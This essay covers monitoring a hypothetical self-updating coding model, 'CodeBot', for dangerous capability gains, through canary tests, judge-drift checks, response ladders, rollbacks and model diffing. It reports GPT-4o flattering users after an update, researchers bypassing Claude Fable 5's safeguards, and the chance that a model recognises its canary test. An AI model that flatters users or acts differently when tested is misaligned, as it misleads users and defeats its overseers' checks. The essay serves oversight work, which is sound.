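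Privacy rules remove more of the evidence. Anthropic drops any group of tool calls that comes from too few customers, which would probably include the first uses of a new kind of attack. Williams and colleagues' main study left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, calls for logs that minimise personal information and for limits on how long agents keep sensitive data. These protections are sensible, but a redacted log may lack the server address that would show whether an attack worked. A developer that deletes conversations after thirty days can't re-examine March's conversations in June, but it can keep the monthly counts and success rates for each task type.

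Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their requests. The developer also gets no logs from copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

Outside evaluators generally can't see private logs, as OpenAI acknowledges, but they can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The predicted misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, which is better than guessing. However, the study tested the method only for misbehaviour in chat, and conversations that old contain few of the long agent tasks in which a dangerous capability might appear.

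Even a complete log would show only what people have asked for. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The first figure measures human working time and the second measures the model's running time, but Anthropic also concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. If no user has ever asked CodeBot to break into a power station's control system, its logs contain no successes or failures at that task.

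## What to do when an alarm sounds: finding the cause, re-evaluating, rolling back

Even a good test for a rare event can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one in 200 CodeBot updates lets a skilled outsider reach the danger threshold with the model. The canary test catches 80% of these updates and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 20,000 updates, the 100 dangerous ones set off 80 alarms, and the other 19,900 set off 199. Only 80 of the 279 alarms, or 29%, are correct.

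At 144 checkpoints a month, that makes about two alarms a month. A developer who withdrew the product after every alarm would do so unnecessarily about 17 times a year, and its staff would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms. But a 29% chance of a dangerous gain is too high to leave until the next weekly meeting. The first response should therefore be quick, cause little disruption and be easy to undo.

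Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and how often the alarm is right depends heavily on it. If CodeBot is so close to the line that one update in 20 crosses it, the same alarm is right 81% of the time, compared with 4% if only one update in 2,000 does.

### Finding the cause, cheapest check first

The developer should first repeat the test on fresh tasks. If the repeat also raises an alarm, the probability of a real gain rises from 29% to 97%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 7.5%, which is still 15 times as high as before the first alarm. A developer who stopped there would catch only 64% of real gains instead of 80%, so a further repeat with more tasks is worth a few hundred dollars.

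The 97% figure holds only if chance causes the false alarms. A broken scoring program will make the same mistake on fresh tasks, so the developer should also run the saved baseline version at the same time, on the same servers. If the new checkpoint scores 33 and the baseline's score has risen from 20 to 32, the new checkpoint probably didn't cause the alarm.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
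|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the test on fresh tasks | The score falls back to about 20 |
| Serving stack | Run the baseline version on today's servers | The baseline's score has risen too, though old answers still get their old scores |
| Scoring | Score a set of old answers again | The scores of unchanged answers have moved |
| Users and tools | Replay past requests, and remove new tools one at a time | The gain disappears with the old requests or tools |
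| Model | Swap the old weights, instructions and memory back in, one at a time | The gain disappears with one of them |

If the cause is a new tool, the alarm was still valid, but the developer now knows that removing the tool is enough.

Sometimes there is no single cause. In October 2025, after users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse, a group of engineers spent a working week investigating full-time (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo, 2025). They tested each type of hardware separately and retired some older machines that did slightly worse. A sampling bug made some replies switch language in mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time the software summarised a long conversation to free up space, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Users had connected more tools of their own. The engineers also found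 two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, a difference that can set off a fingerprint test, but they concluded that it did not affect performance.

### Three serving faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard it can be to check the serving stack. From 5 August 2025, the company mistakenly sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

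Two more faults appeared in late August. A configuration error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so some English conversations contained Thai or Chinese characters. New code for choosing tokens also exposed an old compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable token. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as well to be safe.

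Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases to small groups, but none of them caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in question. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's load change. It began deploying a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

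A canary test of CodeBot's size would probably have missed it too. At 0.8%, fewer than one of 100 attempts would go to a wrong server on average. At 16%, about 16 would, and if they all failed, CodeBot's expected score would drop from 20 to 16.8, which is less than one standard deviation. Anthropic has since developed evaluations meant to distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

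These faults made the model worse, but repairing one can look like a gain in capability. Suppose CodeBot can solve 24% of tasks, but a faulty server makes one attempt in six fail while the developer records the baseline, so the baseline is 20%. After engineers repair the server, the score rises to 24%, and the CUSUM with a limit of 13 raises an alarm after about 16 days on average.

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another series of complaints to the product around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes at different times:

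- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code.
- On 26 March it shipped a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short.

Because each change affected different requests at different times, the combined effect looked like a general decline in the model. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Reliably detecting a change of 3 points takes about 1,400 paired tasks if the two versions disagree on a fifth of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public. It also reports that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852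 session files and found that Claude was starting to edit code sooner, after less research.

### Did the product change, or the judge?

An alarm can also come from a change in the judge model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell this from a change in the product. In the basic set-up, a cheap judge scores every answer from a product and an expensive judge scores a sample. An e-process then collects evidence that the product's quality has fallen. To this, Li adds a second e-process that watches only the expensive judge:

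1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have scored. These are the anchors.
2. After every fifth new answer from the product, the monitor picks one anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.
3. It calculates the gap g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, where all three numbers lie between 0 and 1.
4. It bets that the gap has moved away from its original average, q<sub>0</sub>. One bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q<sub>0</sub> − g) and grows if the judge has become harsher. The other uses g − q<sub>0</sub> and grows if the judge has become more lenient.
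5. It raises an alarm when any wealth reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

With five qualities and an α of 10%, the limit is 100. Suppose people gave an anchor 0.75 and the original judge agreed, so the gap was 0.5. If the new judge gives it 0.5, the gap falls to 0.375, and with λ = 1 the bet on a harsher judge grows by 12.5%. About 40 such results in a row would set off the alarm, and collecting them takes 200 new answers.

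The anchors are old answers with fixed human scores, so the product cannot influence them. If the judge's scores for them change, the judge must have changed. When the product alarm sounds, the monitor therefore waits for a set number of further answers, called the guard window, before assigning blame. If the anchor alarm sounds before the window closes, or has already sounded, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, it is "system".

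Li tested this on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the expensive judge and 200 anchors. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. In one of the two real changes to the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. In the other, the model stayed the same but received stricter instructions, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23. The table shows how often the verdict was correct, with a guard window of 300 for the stricter instructions.

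| What changed | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product quality | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The success with the new judge model is only weak evidence that the attribution rule works. The product monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have set it off. The test shows only that the anchors can detect a small change, with a typical delay of about 500 items. The stricter instructions do test the rule, because they made a healthy product look worse. With a guard window of 50 instead of 300, the number of correct verdicts on chatbot answers falls from 110 to 91.

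The method can fail when there are too few anchors or they are re-scored too rarely. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores in a setup with only 50 anchors, one of which was re-scored after every twentieth answer. The product alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm, and the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 98 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers.

Li calls the rolling z-test the industry's default way to monitor a judge. The test compares the latest scores with the baseline after every new observation, allowing a 5% chance of error each time. On the same chatbot anchors, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing changed, and in 16 of 60 runs it raised the alarm before the change happened. A more careful classical method kept false alarms within limits but detected the new judge model only 8% of the time.

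An average score can hide a change in one area. In another experiment, Li lowered the helpfulness of creative-writing answers alone. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the answers. At the same sampling rate, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it in about 72% of runs. CodeBot could likewise become much better at attacking one kind of software while its overall score barely moved, so the developer should check the parts of the score before dismissing an alarm as noise.

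The complete set-up costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real falls in quality. Even the complete set-up almost never detected when answers to mathematics questions got worse, or when the length of the product's answers became less suitable. The anchors are pooled across topics, so a change in the judge that affected only its scoring of code would be hard to detect. The human scores can also become outdated if people's idea of a good answer changes.

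CodeBot's developer would have to change one part of the rule. If the judge and the product change together, the verdict is "judge", because the product's scores are no longer trustworthy. This avoids needless rollbacks of a healthy product, but for a dangerous capability it could lead the developer to dismiss an alarm about a real gain. Experts or a saved copy of the old judge should therefore re-score the new checkpoint's answers before the developer closes the alarm.

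Once an alarm has sounded, the developer can also have the judge rescore all 200 anchors immediately instead of waiting for random draws. If each anchor is a record of 50,000 tokens, this costs about $80 at $8 per million tokens.

### A ladder of responses

The developer has to limit the risk while these checks are running. It should decide beforehand who may do what, because an engineer who gets an alarm at night may not dare to stop a profitable product without permission. A ladder for CodeBot could look like this:

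| Response | When | Who may order it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause learning from users | Any canary alarm | Engineer on duty | 30 minutes |
| Hold the next update | Any canary alarm | Engineer on duty | Before the next checkpoint ships |
| Restrict tools or users | A canary alarm when a real gain would bring CodeBot close to the danger threshold | Head of safety | 4 hours |
| Run the full evaluation | A repeat confirms the alarm and no fault explains it | Head of safety | Start within 3 days, finish in 3 weeks |
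| Roll back | A confirmed alarm close to the danger threshold, or a full evaluation that finds the model too dangerous | Head of safety | Decide within 1 day, complete within 2 |

The tripwire calculation allowed only two weeks for the full evaluation and new safeguards, but the specialists need three for the evaluation alone. Pausing learning and holding updates provide the extra time. The score could otherwise rise by up to 1.5 points a week, but it should stop rising once the system stops changing, so the margin lasts longer. A deadline is still needed because outsiders may find better ways of using the version already in service.

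A deadline for investigating an alarm works only if something happens when people miss it. Under a rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the highest-priority alerts about a model's activity during development go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI wrote the rule for suspicious actions, such as attempts to get around a security boundary, but it would suit capability alarms too. Under such a rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, and anyone who wants to continue has to show why that is safe.

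More consequential decisions can go through more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process is reasonable for a release but too slow for the first hour of an alarm. For CodeBot, it would make sense to let one engineer stop the learning but require the head of safety's agreement to restart it.

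### Choosing a response by expected cost

Suppose a canary alarm has sounded, and a real gain would put CodeBot across the line. As before, the numbers are invented. The developer fears an incident costing $1 billion. If the gain is real and nobody acts, it estimates the chance of that incident at 1 in 2,000 per day, so the expected harm is $500,000 a day. Taking away CodeBot's debugger and network access costs $30,000 a day in lost business and prevents 80% of the harm. A rollback prevents all of it, but costs $200,000 upfront, plus $10,000 for each day without the improvements.

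Repeating the test takes a day. If the second result confirms the alarm, a full evaluation follows, which takes three weeks. For each response, the table adds its cost to the harm that remains.

| Response | First day, 29% chance of a real gain | Next three weeks, 97% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep serving the new version | $145,000 | $10.2 million |
| Restrict the tools | $59,000 | $2.7 million |
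| Roll back | $210,000 | $410,000 |

The developer should restrict the model's tools at once and roll the model back if a repeat of the test confirms the alarm. On the first day, restricting the tools is better than rolling back, however likely it is that the capability gain is real, because a restriction is much easier to impose and lift.

The chance of an incident is the least certain of these inputs. If it were a tenth as high, restricting the tools on the first day would no longer be worthwhile, but a rollback would still be the cheapest response after confirmation. If CodeBot were far below the danger threshold and the chance were a hundredth as high, continuing to serve the current version during the evaluation would cost $102,000 in expected harm, less than the rollback would cost.

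### What a rollback does not undo

Rolling back requires a complete copy of the earlier version, including the instructions, tools and settings it had when it passed the full evaluation. Storage isn't the main obstacle. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, so a month's 144 checkpoints take up 288 terabytes. Keeping only one checkpoint a day and every baseline would take far less space.

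Choosing which version to restore is harder. After a sudden jump, going back one checkpoint may be enough. But if each checkpoint added 0.1 points to CodeBot's success rate, going back one removes only 0.1 points. The baseline is safer because it passed a full evaluation, but it may be months old and lack later security fixes. The developer would have to add these fixes and rerun the canary test.

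The capability can persist in the memory after the developer restores the old weights. If the newer CodeBot saved a working attack procedure in a skill file, the older one may be able to read and follow it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of their actions, warns that errors in memory and feedback can persist through updates. Restoring the memory from a backup would solve this, but it would also delete everything users had legitimately saved since the backup. The developer could instead lock the skill files written since the suspect update and release each one after checking it.

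If every user's copy learns separately, there is no single earlier version to restore. The developer can reset all the copies to their shared starting point, but users would then lose everything their copies have learned. Otherwise, it has to test the copies to find the dangerous ones. With a million users, even a single attempt at one task per copy would cost $3.56 million.

Other companies may have built products on the new version. Their software can break if a rollback changes the format of the model's answers or removes an ability they rely on. The developer can limit this by naming the fallback version in advance and letting customers test against it.

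A developer cannot roll back weights it has published. It can stop distributing them, but anyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy, so the full evaluation and its safety margin have to come before publication. The developer also cannot take back what CodeBot has already written, because an exploit that a user has saved keeps working whichever version of the model the developer serves.

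Training can also bring the gain back. If CodeBot's developer, training at Composer's pace, restores an old checkpoint in the morning and resumes training on the same conversations, the gain could return by evening. Before resuming training, the developer needs to find out which data or reward produced the gain. One way is to train two private copies, one with the security researchers' conversations and one without, and run the canary test on both.

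### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a released model concerned the model's behaviour, not its capabilities. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger. The case is still useful because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline and explains why the company released the update despite a warning.

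OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). OpenAI used a quick, partial remedy first and the complete one afterwards, as in the ladder for CodeBot.

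Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users had liked the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the positive results, and it launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The Decoder describes a sharper conflict, in which the team responsible for the model's tone warned that the update was too sycophantic and managers approved it anyway to favour engagement.

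The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests the changes only separately can miss such an effect. They could also miss a change in capability this way, for instance if new weights make much better use of a new tool.

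The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that in March, before the update, Sam Altman and other company leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Evaluations show that an older version is safe only in the ways they test, and no release evaluation had measured sycophancy.

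OpenAI changed its process so that behaviour problems can now block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Pauses and restrictions over capability in 2026

No developer seems to have documented rolling back a released model because a repeated test found a dangerous gain in capability. But fears about what models could do led to several pauses and restrictions in 2026.

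Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government put the model under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A plan to restrict some users can turn into a complete shutdown if the developer cannot tell which users the restriction covers.

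Anthropic concluded that the researchers had not revealed any dangerous new capability. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and sent blocked requests to a weaker model. These changes interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Comparing the result with weaker models was a good check, and CodeBot's developer could do the same whenever an alarm rests on one impressive success.

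According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, reportedly because of the models' hacking ability. A limited release is much easier to reverse than a general one because few people depend on the model yet.

OpenAI's pause in August came closest to the lower steps of the ladder. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level and partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It let workloads resume one at a time, once each met stricter security rules, and gave priority to safety and alignment research.

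## Capabilities that no test probes

If none of CodeBot's alarms goes off for six months, its developer has good evidence that CodeBot has not become much better at tasks like the 100 in the canary test. That evidence covers only the kinds of task the security specialists chose from. CodeBot could have gone from failing every task of some other kind to solving all of them without any change in its score.

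What a missing alarm implies about other capabilities depends on how often a gain in them would also raise the canary score. Let π be the chance that an update brings a dangerous gain, b the chance that the test raises an alarm if it does, and a the chance of a false alarm. If no alarm sounds, the chance of a dangerous gain becomes

π(1 − b) / [π(1 − b) + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

In the earlier exploit-writing example, the chance of a dangerous gain was 1 in 200 (π), the chance that such a gain would set off the alarm was 80% (b), and the chance of a false alarm was 1% (a). A result without an alarm therefore lowers the chance of a dangerous gain to about 1 in 990. If a dangerous gain in a capability outside the test is just as likely but would set off the alarm only 10% of the time, the same result lowers its chance only to about 1 in 220.

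### Four ways to miss a gain

| Why the test misses it | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the capability | CodeBot, a coding product, becomes good at talking employees into giving up passwords | Open-ended search, incident reports |
| The developer listed it but does not test it | Knowledge of how to grow viruses is on the watch list, but no test runs between full evaluations | A small regular test |
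| It needs several skills or a stored memory | CodeBot can write exploits and can map a network, and a saved skill file teaches it to combine the two | Long tasks, with real memories loaded |
| Only some users' copies have it | One company's copy has learned from two years of its security team's work | Tests on many copies |

The cheapest problem to fix is the lack of a test for a listed capability. Running 20 very hard tasks a month for each of ten capabilities would take 2,400 attempts a year and cost about $8,500. Like the checkpoint check, such a test would miss small gains but would probably catch a large jump.

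Testing for differences between users' copies costs much more. If the developer tests 30,000 randomly chosen copies and finds the capability in none of them, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 have it. With a million users, up to 100 copies could still be dangerous. The tests would cost about $107,000 even if one attempt per copy were enough to reveal the capability.

### Whether capabilities rise together

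The main reply to this problem is that models tend to improve at everything at once, so a broad test should give warning of gains it does not measure. There is a lot of evidence for the first half. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. This method looks for hidden factors that explain why scores vary together, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

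Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span a long period look more closely related than they are. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove this effect from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. About half the variation in that factor tracked the models' release dates. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out no change in the true share.

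Model size has a similar effect. According to Zhu, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adjusted scores on another leaderboard for size, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, each from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. This modest improvement reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. Even the better prediction leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, and a dangerous specialised skill could easily be in that part.

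The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method on four benchmarks. One component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The later group contains just four models, so this is only weak evidence.

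Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for benchmark scores rising together. In a "deep" world, the scores all depend on one underlying ability, so a developer can hardly raise one without raising the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark data would look about the same either way. Epoch AI also found a second, smaller component in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

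For CodeBot, whether the abilities are separate matters more than the exact size of the factor. If they are, an update that trains only one of them will improve only that one. All these studies compare different models, and successive updates of one model can differ in narrower ways.

Experiments with narrow training suggest that one capability can often change without showing up in tests of others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected training data to suit one benchmark at a time, for ten benchmarks. Each resulting model did best, or tied for best, on the benchmark its data had targeted. Related benchmarks sometimes improved too, but targeting a test of language understanding lowered scores on tests of knowledge. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to judge research, using citations as the training signal. The smaller of its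 two main models changed by between −0.5 and +0.6 points on five general benchmarks, so a broad early-warning test would have missed any change in its ability to judge research.

It seems safest to rely on a broad test mainly when the developer replaces the underlying model, because that change probably affects many abilities. Retraining on users' coding sessions is narrower, and a broad test may be unlikely to detect what it adds. Narrow training can sometimes have wider effects, however. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that adding computer code to a model's training data can improve its reasoning in ordinary language.

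Narrow training can also show the developer how far a capability could rise. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still performed worse than OpenAI o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. If a private copy of CodeBot stays far below a danger threshold after such training, a few weeks of ordinary use are unlikely to take the served version past it. The developer would have to repeat the exercise after a major update, and it covers only capabilities that someone thought to train.

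### Automated search for new capabilities

A language model can suggest capabilities that the developer has not thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model invents tasks and another attempts them. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that counted as interestingly new, in 25 groups. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed at some seemingly trivial operations. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses a more systematic method, in which a model divides a field into capabilities and writes tasks for each. The software chooses which capabilities to test and estimates performance on the rest. For mathematics, this method produced 78 capabilities and more than 8,500 tasks.

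Both methods can find gaps in a human-made list. But the groups GPT-4o produced included puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics, creative writing and legal texts, all of which a person would have listed too.

Comparing two versions of a model directly avoids the need for a list of capabilities to test. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and the model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "version B uses more tables". A judge model then checked the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, including a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

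The same method failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues also point out that their evaluation covers only the differences a method reports, not those it misses. For CodeBot, the prompts should be difficult security tasks, because a new skill would rarely show up in ordinary chat.

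Automated search also produces many false findings. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several existing approaches and found that 40 to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. The remedy is to spend half the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them, and then to apply a stricter standard of evidence. Suppose the search tests K hypotheses about CodeBot and the developer accepts a false discovery rate of α. It ranks the hypotheses by e-value, the measure of evidence from the betting tests, and accepts the top k if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least

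K / (αk)

With 50 hypotheses and a rate of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 500. If five are strong, each needs only 100.

This kept false discoveries near the target but reduced the number of true ones by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the loss with a method called DISCO, which sets K to the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of a preset maximum. DISCO requires the search to use only rough categories of evidence when choosing what to test next. It also assumes that a model's answers do not depend on earlier queries, so CodeBot's developer would have to run DISCO on a copy with learning switched off. For dangerous capabilities, allowing a false discovery rate above 10% may be sensible, because specialists can discard a false lead but cannot follow up one that the filter removed.

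### Red-teaming and incident reports

Red-teamers try to make a model do something harmful, and adapt their approach to its answers. *CART* (2026) compared automated red-teaming of this kind with replaying the fixed cases it started from. The adaptive version usually found higher failure rates, by a margin that varied between models. Fixed cases therefore miss weaknesses even near the topics they cover.

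The results are hard to compare over time, because more searching finds more failures, just as more requests make a first success in the logs more likely. CodeBot's developer would have to test the old and new versions with the same red-teaming software and the same search budget before treating a rise in failures as a gain in capability. It would also have to check whether the rise came from new abilities or from weaker refusals.

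Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody predicted, and they can come from any user's copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest borrowing from drug safety, where regulators collect reports of side effects and watch broader health records for harm. The puzzling emails about ChatGPT that reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 were an early report of this kind. But reports arrive after the harm has begun. If an attacker uses CodeBot to break into a company's network, the company may not know that CodeBot was involved, and the attacker won't report it.

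Even a good report may leave the cause of a harm unclear. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that harm from a learning system could come from its original training, from what it learned later, or from both. He suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system learned from use so that investigators can check afterwards.

### Estimating what the logs have not shown

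A statistical method from wartime codebreaking can estimate how many kinds of request the developer has yet to see. Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed to know how likely the next item in a sequence was to be of a type that had not appeared before. If f<sub>1</sub> types have appeared exactly once among n items, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is

f<sub>1</sub> / n

Suppose CodeBot's log contains 10,000 requests, and 120 task types appear only once. The chance that the next request is of an unseen type is then about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. This is because, if we removed one request at random, its type would be missing from the rest of the log only if it were one of those 120 requests.

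The estimate becomes more accurate as the log grows, but the mathematical guarantee, reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), assumes independent samples. A new class of beginners who all send similar requests would violate that assumption. The estimate is also unstable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three of its six different answers appear once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. If one of those three had matched the most common answer instead, the estimate would have been 2/15, or 13%.

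The result also depends on how finely the developer divides requests into types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the idea to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times and applied it to wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. When they also distinguished types by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the number of types rose from 14 to 78 and the poorly covered share grew. With a still finer division, situations seen fewer than five times made up about 95% of expected use. CodeBot's 1.2% would also rise if the developer split "write a new exploit" by the kind of software under attack. The figure is therefore most useful for comparing months under one fixed set of types.

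However the developer divides them, the estimate covers only what users ask for. The attack on a power station that no user has requested adds nothing to the 1.2%, even if CodeBot could carry it out perfectly. *STADS* (2018) describes the same limit in software testing, where programs called fuzzers feed random inputs to other software. Its estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that an undiscovered error remains, but only among the inputs that the fuzzer searches, and an attacker will search outside them.

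### Looking inside the model

Barez hopes that monitoring a model's internal structure will eventually cost less than testing its behaviour and detect changes earlier. If researchers knew which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check that those features still work after every batch of updates. He acknowledges that the tools do not exist yet, because current methods describe a model that stays fixed. His example also concerns a known mechanism that might disappear, whereas a new capability may depend on structures that nobody has identified.

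Comparing the internals of two versions of a model could reveal capabilities that no test probes. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained software to describe the internal activity of two models using a single list of features, part of which was reserved for features that only one model has. The software found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, although no one had specified what to look for. In an artificial test with known answers, the method found more of the real differences than a standard method did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a difference is the worse mistake in a safety audit.

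In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic used internal comparisons to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training. If CodeBot can recognise its canary test, an unchanged score may show only how it behaves when tested.

Narrow training can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models. The researchers ran random web text through each model before and after this training and measured how its internal activity on the first few words differed. A language model given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the two versions. But mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. CodeBot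 learns from all kinds of programming work, so its traces would probably be faint.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) improved the feature method for narrow training and found the features responsible for the trained behaviour in ten models. The largest had 9 billion weights, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

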